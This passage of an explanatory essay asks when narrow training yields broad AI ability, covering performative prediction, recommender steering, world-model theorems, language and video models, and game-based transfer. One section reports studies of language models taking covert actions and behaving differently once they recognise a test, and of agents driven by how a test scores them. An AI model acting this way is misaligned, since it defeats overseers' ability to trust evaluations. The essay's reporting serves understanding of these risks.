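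The first model learns from old records and predicts that home cooks will choose cookery 70 per cent of the time. Once the site starts using the model, they choose it 74 per cent of the time. The site retrains the model to predict 74 per cent, and the actual rate rises to 74.8. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the actual rate both settle at 75 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the data that results from its use leaves it unchanged.

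The stable model does not have the lowest possible error. If tastes start a distance μ from one half and the strength of the influence is ε, the stable prediction is ½ + μ/(1 − ε), while the prediction with the lowest performative risk is ½ + μ/(1 − 2ε). Here μ and ε are both 0.2, so the best prediction is about 83 per cent. Home cooks would then choose cookery only 77 per cent of the time, so the prediction would be too high. Its average squared error would still be lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because the higher prediction makes tastes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

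Plain retraining never finds this advantage. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to any learning method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A stable model can accurately predict the behavior of people it has influenced without containing any information about that influence. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the stable model is the same however strong the influence is. In another, methods for finding a stable model reach the highest possible performative risk.

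Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish *learning*, where a platform finds patterns in people's behaviour, from *steering*, where it moves their behaviour towards its predictions. Both can make predictions accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't show which has happened. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the real outcomes.

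### Profiting from influence without a model of it

If steering reduces a system's error, training might produce it even though nobody asked for it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when this happens. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's data caused by its own behaviour. For example, a recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better, but also by making them more predictable or driving away those who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the training method does not respond to it. For instance, a method that minimises only the current error will not respond to a benefit that arrives later.

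In one test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. At each step it can cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by half a point but raises its reward at the next step by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points, and one that always defects averages −½. The agent's policy was a single number that set its chance of defecting, and Krueger and colleagues trained it to maximise only its immediate reward. It learned to defect, as they intended.

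Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward had not changed. An agent that happened to cooperate tended to start its next step in a better position, so it scored higher and the method copied it.

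A simpler method, which kept an average reward for each action, sometimes failed the same test without a population. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −½. But the agent usually repeated its last move, so each average came mostly from rounds in which the previous move was the same. This made the two averages almost equal. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

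A policy that consists of one number has no room for a model of the world or of itself. Training favoured an action for its delayed effect, but nothing inside the agent predicted that effect. So steering users is not evidence that a recommender models them or its influence on them. A very narrow system can develop a harmful side effect without gaining any knowledge it could apply to other tasks.

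Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender, a one-layer network, accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Because the users' responses were built into the simulation, the results don't show how strongly real readers respond. They do show that changing only the training method can make a recommender steer users more, even if the measure of success stays the same. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, so tests on weaker ones may not reveal the problem.

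### An agent inside its own environment

The theorems about general agents leave out most of this feedback. They assume the agent is separate from its environment, so nothing in the environment can rewrite the agent's policy. But a real dispatching program runs on the firm's computers, its routes become next year's training data, and a manager can retrain or replace it.

The theorems don't apply if the computers and the manager are counted as part of the environment's state, because Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A program cannot see everything about the computer it runs on, and it cannot bring itself back once the firm has deleted it. A complete model of the firm would also include the program. The program could not run a full simulation of itself, because that simulation would need to run another, and so on. It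 would have to simplify its model of itself somewhere. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect that a capable agent represents itself, though they don't rule it out.

A full model of consequences must be much larger still to include people's reactions. When thirty vans cause a jam on the bridge, other drivers decide whether to wait or turn round. If the vans return every morning, commuters may change their hours, and the council may ban the vans after enough complaints. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a world model meant to foresee harm from an AI system must cover people's minds and social lives as well as physics, because the system's actions affect both. He is describing what a safety device would need, not what training tends to produce. He also thinks that theories of human behaviour predict much less than theories of nature, so such a model would often have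 to give a wide range of possible outcomes.

A system that could predict all these reactions would know a lot about psychology and politics, and much of that would be useful for other tasks. But if the firm scores each day's routes separately and the council takes three years to act, predicting the ban doesn't improve the program's scores. A detailed model of people would be much more useful to a program that negotiates contracts over many months, because its later rewards depend on how those people remember its earlier offers.

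### Circling for time, and recognising a test

A system can use information about its own workings without representing itself as something that people train. The Sokoban agent sometimes walked in a circle before it touched a box, although it lost points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and that they tended to start when the plan was poor. They scored plans out of 100 by how well they matched the agent's later moves. Plans averaged 51 at the start of a circle and 68 at comparable moments without one, and the match improved about 60 per cent faster during circles than at other times. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared.

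Training apparently favoured the delay because the agent cannot undo a hasty push. Its behaviour depends on how complete its plan is, a fact about the agent rather than the board. The delay may require only that no particular push has a strong signal. Nothing in the result suggests that the network represents itself as an agent or contains information about training or tests.

Language models provide much richer examples. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 14 tasks that involved reasoning about itself and others. The model showed moderate awareness that it was an AI, but it was much weaker at using such knowledge, for example in tasks it could complete only by noticing that it had to modify itself or a future copy of itself.

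A year later, models' ability to recognise tests had begun to interfere with the results. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to reduce covert misbehaviour by language models and found that they were getting better at recognising tests. In an experimental OpenAI training run, the rate of this *evaluation awareness* rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. OpenAI reported that the new training cut the rate of covert actions by its model o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but warned that greater awareness of tests might have distorted the result. The Decoder, in *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, reported that the researchers had found that recognising a test caused models to misbehave less. In August 2026 METR, another organisation that evaluates AI systems, found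 that agents in a test seemed driven mainly by understanding how it scored them.

All these systems were already general, so they do not show a narrow system acquiring a self-model. Their training text included much writing about AI systems and how people test them, so they could learn about themselves as they learned about other subjects. A dispatching program's logs contain no such text. If the firm trained the program on both simulated and real traffic, the program might still learn to tell the two apart, because simulated drivers never take a wrong turn and it could give them tighter schedules. It would need only one bit of memory to store that distinction, and could then behave differently in a simulated test without representing that it is a program or that anyone is testing it.

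## When has a narrow objective produced broad ability, and when has it not?

A parcel-dispatching program could predict traffic, its own effect on traffic and how much the council would tolerate, and still produce only routes. Suppose a hospital wanted to use it to position ambulances, a job that depends on much the same knowledge of the city. The program would need three things that a world model doesn't supply by itself: knowledge of traffic conditions at three in the morning, when no parcels move; a way to be told that the goal is now to reach any address within eight minutes; and a way to use what it knows about roads to decide where an ambulance should wait.

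In general, a system with a world model needs three further things before it has broad ability:

1. Coverage. Its training data include much more than the original task requires.
2. Instruction. It has some way to receive a new task.
3. Choice. It has a procedure that uses the model to decide what to do.

These conditions help sort the evidence, but no theorem supports them, and a system can meet each one partly. Developers can also supply a missing condition later, for instance by adding a planner, but then the result is mostly deliberate. Kelvin's tide predictor meets none of the three. Zhu notes that "world" in "world model" refers to an ambition to learn knowledge useful across many environments and tasks, rather than to model one narrow system for one application. That ambition is mostly about coverage, and many models that researchers call world models don't achieve it.

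### New goals and new surroundings

Training has to cover more for some kinds of new task than for others. Positioning ambulances in the same city is a new goal in familiar surroundings. If the surroundings also change, the program needs a model of what causes what.

Suppose the bridge has a warning sign. There is a queue on 20 per cent of mornings, and the sign is lit on 90 per cent of those mornings and on 5 per cent of the others. When the sign is lit, there is a queue about 82 per cent of the time. The bridge is worth taking only if the chance of a queue is below about 29 per cent, so a van should use the ring road when the sign is lit. The program doesn't need to know why the sign and the queue go together, and it still wouldn't if its goal changed to finding queues, perhaps to sell ice cream to the drivers.

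Now the council switches the sign on for a week to test the bulbs. If a sensor normally lights the sign when it detects a queue, the test doesn't affect traffic, so the chance of a queue stays at 20 per cent and the bridge saves 2.4 minutes on average. But if drivers cause the queue by braking when they see the sign, the chance rises to 82 per cent and the bridge takes about 15 minutes longer. The old records fit both explanations equally well.

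Richens and colleagues use an abstract case of this kind to show that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. An agent can pursue new goals knowing only the transition probabilities, but it can almost never tell from them which of two simultaneous facts causes the other.

The result about changed environments comes from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). Richens and Everitt study an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that affects its score but not its surroundings. Something outside then changes the surroundings, for example by forcing the sign on. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions. They compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor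 cannot experiment on the patients to find out which diseases it cures or which side effects it causes.

They prove that, in almost all environments, if the agent decides optimally after every such change and every random mixture of changes, the whole network of causes and probabilities behind its score can be recovered from its decisions. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, the recovered network may omit weak causes, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

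The proof relies on finding the point where a decision flips, as in the theorem about goals. Suppose the van has to choose before anyone can see the bridge, and the program has information only about the council's plans. With probability q the council will close a lane, which always causes a queue. Otherwise it will only switch on the sign. If the sign has no effect on traffic, the chance of a queue is q + 0.2(1 − q), which passes 29 per cent when q is about 11 per cent. A perfect program switches to the ring road at that point, so an observer who sees the switch can calculate the 20 per cent from the value of q.

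This theorem is the most relevant to the worry about accidental generality because it doesn't start from an agent that already pursues many goals. If an agent can achieve a single fixed objective in a great many altered environments, it must have knowledge that would be useful for any other objective defined over the same variables. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain "how general competence can arise from narrow training objectives".

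But in this theorem the variety comes entirely from the environments. Richens and Everitt warn that a program can have a reason to learn causes without having the means to learn them. If the records fit both explanations of the sign, no amount of training on them will show which is right. The theorem also covers only what influences the score. The program would have to learn how the sign works, but it could learn nothing about the parts of the city that never delay a van.

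### Guessing the next word

The best-known case of broad ability from a narrow objective is the language model. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages, only to predict the next fragment of text. To get a summary, the developers added "TL;DR:" after an article, because people online write that before a short version. The summaries were worse without it. GPT-2 could also translate roughly from French into English, although OpenAI had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training text and afterwards found only about 10 megabytes of French in it.

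GPT-3, which followed in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly and got about 80 per cent of three-digit sums right, but only about 9 per cent of five-digit ones. Its developers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

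These models met the instruction condition without anyone building a way to instruct them. Their training text is full of questions followed by answers and headings followed by the matching content, so they can treat a request as more text to continue. They met the choice condition in a similar way. GPT-3 had no planner, but its training text records a huge number of human decisions, and predicting what a competent person would write next in effect produces that writing. The drawback is that the output of such a predictor tends to match whatever quality the context suggests, as when the chess network played worse after a poor opening.

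Whether a narrow objective produced broad ability depended mostly on what the training data covered, and programming gives a fairly clean comparison. In 2021 OpenAI tested several models on short programming problems, all of them trained to predict the next fragment of text. GPT-3 solved none of the problems. GPT-J, a model from another group with about a thirtieth as many adjustable numbers, solved 11 per cent, and about 8 per cent of its training text was computer code. When OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3's design further on a large collection of Python programs, it solved 29 per cent.

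Language models have since become far more capable. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 94.6 per cent on graduate-level science questions and 82 per cent on a test of administering computers with typed commands. Fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning now follow training on prediction, so prediction alone didn't produce those scores.

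### Fridges, apples and rules about words

Some researchers think that text prediction teaches much less about the world than these results suggest. Benjamin Spiegel argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that language models learn large sets of rules about how symbols follow one another. His example is the sentence "The fridge is in the apple", which is grammatical but absurd. A person rejects it because fridges are bigger than apples. A model could instead treat "the fridge" and "the apple" as separate grammatical categories and learn a rule that the apple can be in the fridge but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every pair of things and appear to know their sizes.

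Spiegel adds that the Othello results are a poor guide to language. A list of moves determines the whole board, but no description determines the whole physical world, and physical tasks such as sweeping a floor or washing dishes can't be done with pen and paper. His main argument is that training on next-word prediction keeps only what helps to predict the next word, so if something easier to learn than a world model predicts well enough, training will probably find that instead.

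That last claim fits the evidence from Othello and the simulated planets. But it isn't obvious whether a rule for each pair of objects or a size for each object is easier to learn. For 10,000 kinds of object, a rule for each ordered pair means about 100 million rules, while a rough size for each kind takes only 10,000 numbers and also covers pairs that never appear together in the text. Limited capacity in a network therefore somewhat favors storing the sizes, which would be a very small piece of knowledge about the world. GPT-3's arithmetic is only weak evidence for the same effect, because a real method of addition would not have collapsed at five digits.

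Even if Spiegel is right about how language models work, the worry about general capability would remain, because a large enough collection of surface rules that translated, summarised and wrote programs would still be broadly capable. But the world-model explanation would fail, since the breadth would have come from the breadth of the text and not from a surplus in a world model. Language models would then give even less reason to expect breadth from a system trained on one small domain.

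### Mazes in a video generator

Video generators train on a similar objective, producing or continuing a clip, with enormous amounts of material from the web. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested what else Google's Veo 3 had learned. *Zero-shot* means that the system attempts a task from a prompt alone, with no training for it. The researchers gave Veo a first frame and a written instruction, then examined the eight-second video it produced. To find the edges in a photograph, for example, they asked for a video in which the edges turn into black outlines and the objects then fade away. Almost any visual task can be written as an instruction for a video that ends by showing the answer.

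"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" reports trying Veo 3 on 62 tasks twelve times each and measuring its performance more carefully on seven, for a total of 18,384 videos. Nobody had trained Veo 3 for the tests of basic perception, except that removing noise from an image resembles how such models are trained. It managed many of these tests at least some of the time. In 78 per cent of five-by-five mazes, at least one of its ten attempts moved a red circle to the goal without crossing a wall. Veo 2, released roughly half a year earlier, managed 14 per cent. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 3 produced the right number within ten attempts in up to 93 per cent of cases, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance.

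Ten attempts per maze is generous, because a success rate of about 14 per cent per attempt would be enough to reach 78 per cent if all the mazes were equally hard. A user who didn't already know the solution would also have to check each video. Specialised programs did better than Veo 3 at the tasks they were built for. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Veo 3's best attempts at finding edges scored 0.77, and the best specialised program scored 0.90. On visual puzzles that involved rotating or reflecting an object, Veo 3 did worse than guessing. It also failed to show how to fold laundry or get a sofa through a small door.

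Wiedemer and colleagues treat these results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because performance depends so much on the wording of the prompt. On a task that asked Veo to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random ones. The lower bound is reasonable as a claim about ability, but it is less useful for predicting what a system can do.

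Some of Veo's apparent ability may come from a language model that Google's service uses to rewrite each prompt before Veo receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's language models, could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the picture alone, so Veo probably produced those results itself.

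Veo 3 separated objects better when the prompt asked for a green background than for a white one (0.74 compared with 0.66), possibly because so much footage uses green screens. Its training clips may have contained something similar to a task even if no one trained it on that task. Still, video generators have a wide range of abilities. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes later work in which they outlined organs in medical scans and forecast how a scan would look at a later phase.

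Veo meets the choice condition only loosely. It draws a circle moving through a maze because a video of that fits the prompt, and Wiedemer and colleagues compare this frame-by-frame progress to a language model reasoning in written steps. They didn't test real robots, where a mistake in one frame would affect the next. They still expect video models to become general tools for vision, noting that GPT-3 also did worse than specialised systems on many tasks. They may well be right, and that would be another case of broad data producing broad ability.

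### Hacking as a by-product of programming

The cybersecurity skill of Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a more recent example of an ability that the developer says it did not aim for. Anthropic calls this skill "a direct result of that broader capability" in programming and in carrying out long tasks. It says a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its flaws. According to Digital Watch, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure.

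Outside tests confirm the ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that the model succeeded at the institute's expert-level hacking tasks 73 per cent of the time, and that no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

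These tests measure how skilled the model is, though, not how it acquired that skill. The only evidence on that is Anthropic's account, and a model that was "not explicitly trained" could still have learned from public text and code, which contain many descriptions of security flaws and the changes that fixed them. Separating the contribution of general programming skill from that of security material would require training a comparable model without the security material, and Anthropic reports no such experiment.

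The account is still plausible, because all three conditions hold. The model was trained on a very wide range of text, it accepts instructions in ordinary language, and its training includes practice at choosing actions over long tasks. The new ability was also close to what it already did, since much of the work of repairing software is looking for ways it can fail. So this is good evidence that a broad system can gain a related ability that nobody set out to train, but little evidence about whether a narrow system can.

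*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is closer to a controlled test of how knowledge carries from one kind of computer work to another. It trained a language model to predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions. In one experiment, a model with broad general training but no practice at this task was rewarded only for predictions about a terminal, where a user types commands. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 within 100 training steps. Its scores also rose in three areas it had not practised, from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 for search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 for calls to outside tools.

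The paper concludes that the training strengthened general knowledge of how environments respond and how errors spread, because commands and tool calls look quite different as text. But the gains in the other areas appeared within the first ten steps, which is very little time to learn how search engines behave from terminal sessions. More likely, the model had already learned this from its earlier, much broader training, and a little practice at predicting taught it to use what it knew. A network trained only on terminal sessions would not have had that knowledge.

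### Chess, proteins and weather

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess, shogi and Go better than any person. It satisfies the choice condition better than any language model, because its designers gave it the rules, and it uses this perfect model of how the board changes to search through possible moves before each turn. Yet it stayed entirely narrow. It trained only on the game, and it has no input through which anyone could ask it to do something else. The developers' training method worked for all three games, but they trained a separate network for each, and none of the networks could play the other two games. Its successor, MuZero, had to learn its model, which was unreliable even for other ways of playing the same game.

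*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that nobody should have expected otherwise. In Chollet's view, the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the skill of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which would also have worked for other things. People mistakenly draw the same conclusion about machines. A machine's makers can give it any level of skill at a game, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. AlphaZero trained on about 44 million games of chess, which would take a person 5,000 years at one game an hour, day and night.

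This is a convincing argument that a high score on one task is no sign of broad ability, but it doesn't rule out that training on one task can produce such ability. It also doesn't conflict with the theorems, because Richens and Everitt infer knowledge from success under every possible change to the surroundings, a far stronger requirement than success at a fixed game. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and a system could have a complete causal model of its surroundings and still be slow to learn anything else.

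AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, is useful even though it hardly has a world model under the definition used here. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from known structures, and it outputs a finished shape without describing how the chain folds or what anyone could do to it. Richens and Everitt cite work that found AlphaFold predicts structures accurately without improving the understanding of the underlying biochemistry. Some of its knowledge does carry over to a related question about proteins, since DeepMind later fine-tuned it with new data and a new output to estimate which genetic mutations are likely to cause disease.

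Weather models predict change across the whole planet. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) trained on 39 years of weather records to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. It forecasts ten days ahead by repeatedly feeding its predictions back in as input, and it beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures tested. So it has a rich model that covers the whole of a complicated system. But its data contains no actions, because nobody steers the weather, and it can't answer questions such as where to plant wheat. Microsoft's Aurora went a little further. It trained on many kinds of weather and climate data, and its developers then fine-tuned it to forecast air pollution and ocean waves.

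In both fields, a good model of one domain helped with a neighboring domain, but only after deliberate work. Nobody has reported a weather model that suddenly gained an ability unrelated to the atmosphere or the oceans.

### Where driving simulators come from

Driving is a better test because a car encounters many different things, including other drivers, children, dogs, roadworks and weather, and its own actions affect how the people and animals around it behave. If any narrow data can produce a broad world model, driving data is a good candidate. Developers also have a strong reason to want such a model, since they need to simulate rare accidents.

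In 2023 the British firm Wayve trained GAIA-1 on about 4,700 hours of its own driving recordings from London. The model generates realistic video of what a car's camera would record next, and it responds to both written descriptions and the car's movements. It is a full world model that can take instructions, but it doesn't choose actions, and the scenes it can generate are based on the streets of one city.

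Other developers have since built driving models from models trained on general video. Nvidia first trained its Cosmos models on general video and then made versions for driving. In February 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo reasoned that a simulator trained only on the company's own journeys learns from limited experience, whereas one that starts from general video can produce scenes its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

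Waymo has some of the largest collections of driving data, so its choice is evidence about the limits of training on a single domain. The company evidently did not expect more driving data to teach a network about elephants. Knowledge has moved from general models into driving, but there is no comparable example of a driving model becoming a general one.

### Powerful without being general

A narrow system may still have large effects. Two AI safety researchers debated this online. One had described a future in which systems that pursue easily measured goals gradually come to steer events in place of people. The other objected that very powerful narrow AI should make people better at steering, and that systems able to suppress human objections on purpose would not be narrow. The first replied that the scenario did not depend on whether the systems were narrow.

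They also disagreed about what counts as steering. The objector gave the example of Facebook's news feed, which arguably pushes politics towards polarisation although nobody would call it an agent. The other replied that the feed steers the world only in the sense that a toaster steers it towards more toast. On this view polarisation is a side effect, so improving the feed would not make it better at producing polarisation. This restates the choice condition, because an effect grows with a system's skill when the system selects actions for that effect. But an unplanned effect can also depend on skill. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, the extra drift in users' interests appeared only once the recommender was fairly accurate, though the recommender did not plan it.

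They disagreed most sharply about projects that last for years, which give too little feedback for trial and error. The objector expected developers to train systems to reason well on short tasks and then transfer that skill to long ones. On this view, the systems would understand what they were doing, and so need not be biased towards whatever is easy to measure. The other researcher thought they might well carry over their short-term goals along with their skill, and called it a wide-open empirical question whether a system that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes should also predict well over 1,000. Both the hope and the worry depend on the system generalizing in ways that the training score doesn't measure.

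Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that breadth is worth pursuing. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that even humans are specialists. Evolution made people good at walking and reading faces because survival depended on it, and left them so bad at chess that an ordinary computer beats the world's best player. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

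Their case for specialised machines begins with the "no free lunch" result in mathematics, which shows that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. A method that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on others. They add that a system with a fixed supply of energy achieves more when it uses that energy on fewer tasks, and that competition, in markets as in nature, removes whatever uses too many resources or is too inaccurate for its niche. If they are right, commercial pressure should keep most systems narrow.

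The mathematical result is weaker here than it sounds, since nobody needs to solve every possible problem, and the problems people care about have a lot in common. The argument about energy depends on how much they have in common. Suppose each of ten jobs takes 100 units of computing to learn, and 80 of those units go on knowledge that all ten share. Ten specialists need 1,000 units, while one system that learns all ten jobs needs 80 + 10 × 20 = 280. A firm with only one of the jobs has no reason to use 280 units when a specialist needs 100, but a supplier to ten such firms, each with a different job, does have a reason to train the single system.

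Wiedemer and colleagues point out that general language models have replaced most of the separate programs people once built for translation, summarising and answering questions, even though GPT-3 was worse than many of them and expensive to run. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance falls 9- to 900-fold each year. Specialised models have kept their lead where the relevant data are unlike anything on the web, such as data on protein structures and the atmosphere.

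Goldfeder and colleagues, too, want specialists to start with some general knowledge. They value how quickly a system can learn a new job, so they recommend that it first learn from unlabelled data and then use a world model to plan and to take on new tasks. Such a system would meet all three conditions before it specialised. A delivery firm that followed their advice might well buy a general system and use it for parcels, but it would not train one from its van logs.

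## Does further training on one task make a broad model more able in general?

A delivery firm that bought a general system would probably train it further on parcel delivery, and that training might also make it better at many other jobs. Researchers have tested this idea by training language models on games and puzzles and then giving them maths and science problems. These experiments have controls, which the history of GPT-3 lacks, but they start with models that are already broad, so they can't show how a narrow system becomes broad.

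### Snake and rotated objects

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that accepts pictures as well as text. They trained one copy on 36,000 positions from a version of Snake in which two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board. For each position, the model wrote out its reasoning, then named the best next move and the moves that would kill its snake. It received 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for formatting the answer correctly. They trained a second copy to judge from two pictures of an object whether it had turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

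As a control, Xie and colleagues trained other copies to imitate correct answers from the same game data. They tested every copy on maths questions with pictures, arithmetic questions about scenes of three-dimensional blocks, and geometry:

| Further training | Maths | Block scenes | Geometry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 | 49.1 |
| Snake, by reward | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 | 62.3 |
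| Snake, by imitation | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 | 47.2 |
| Rotation, by reward | 49.3 | 80.7 | 57.9 | 62.6 |
| Rotation, by imitation | 44.0 | 75.4 | 47.5 | 55.6 |

Reward-based training on Snake raised the average by about 13 points (the paper's text gives 12.3), while imitation lowered it by 1.9. In the rotation game, however, imitation added 6.5 points.

The block scenes account for about 70 per cent of the gain from training on Snake, and the maths score rose by less than 2 points. The large jump on block scenes may not have required training on a game, because six other models built from the same Qwen model using more conventional reasoning problems scored between 65 and 83 on those scenes.

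Neither copy practised on maths problems, but the prompts contained some maths. The Snake prompt included an instruction to measure distances along the grid, and the rotation prompts described coordinates, angles and rotation matrices. Without these hints, the averages still reached 59.5 and 61.4, so the hints explain only a small part of the gains.

A copy trained on both games also did slightly better than the untrained model on college-level questions in subjects from art to medicine, scoring 47.7 compared with 45.7. Its total score on seven Atari games rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Most of the gain came from Ms. Pacman and Space Invaders. It did no better at Pong, and its Breakout score fell from 9 to 0.

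### Poker against itself

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three text games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player holds one card and neither sees the third. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and got feedback only at the end of each game, on whether it had won. Since it played both sides, its opponent improved as it did.

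One side may have an advantage, such as moving first. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average *b* of the results for each side in each game, and trained the model on

A = R − b,

where *R* is the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the first player averages 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its maths score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

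The researchers tested the models on six sets of maths problems, a set of graduate-level science questions and a broad exam. The control copies learned by imitating 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. In the table, "Base" means a model without the later tuning that makes it good at following requests.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
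| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Doubling the number of games to imitate made almost no difference. Training on Kuhn poker alone took the smallest Qwen model to 43.4, while training directly on maths problems took it to 46.0. The three-card game provided most of the benefit of practising maths, which suggests that both kinds of training may have brought out the same existing ability.

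The results for tuned models also suggest that the gains from self-play were large mainly where ordinary tuning could have produced them too. Self-play added only 2.0 points for Llama and 1.4 for the DeepSeek model. A tuned version of the smallest Qwen model already scored about 74 on these tests, and self-play raised that by only a point or two.

### Algorithms, logic and number puzzles

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, built more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of problem each, tested them on other categories, and compared their scores with the original model's. Training on algorithms raised the algebra score from 24 to 53 per cent and the geometry score from 1 to 23 per cent. Training on logic raised the score on graph problems from 20 to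 29 per cent. However, training on algebra or games lowered the score on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written as text, by about 2 points.

The model scored about 1 per cent in geometry before this training, which may be partly because it had trouble presenting its answers. The researchers rewarded correct layout as well as correct answers, and they attribute part of the sharp early rise in reward to layout. Their test scores count only correct answers, but a model that has learned the layout may also have more of its answers marked correct.

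In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, which they do not name, on seven kinds of puzzle. These included Sudoku, nonograms (grids filled in from number clues to reveal a picture) and puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. The model earned rewards for correct intermediate steps as well as final answers. Its average score on seven sets of maths problems rose from 44.5 to 48.2 per cent, a gain of 3.7 points. Wong and colleagues report the gain as 8.22 per cent, measured relative to the starting score.

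More than half of that gain came from one test, based on the 2024 Chinese university entrance exam, where the score rose from 33 to 47 per cent. Without it, the average gain would have been 1.9 points. On AIME, an American maths competition with 30 questions, the number of correct answers rose from four to six. Scores on three of the other tests fell slightly. Training on a single type of puzzle had smaller effects, from a gain of 2.3 points for nonograms to a loss of 0.6 for zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house.

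### From maths to other subjects

Developers often train models on maths because the answers are easy to check. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 released models and found that, for most models that did well at maths, the gains did not carry over to other areas. Gains carried over more in models trained by reward than in models trained by imitation, but the models also differed in many other ways.

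They therefore trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths questions. One learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, and another earned rewards only for correct answers. The average maths score rose from 28 per cent to 50 with imitation and 54 with rewards. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, the average rose from 46 per cent to 53 with rewards but fell to 21 with imitation.

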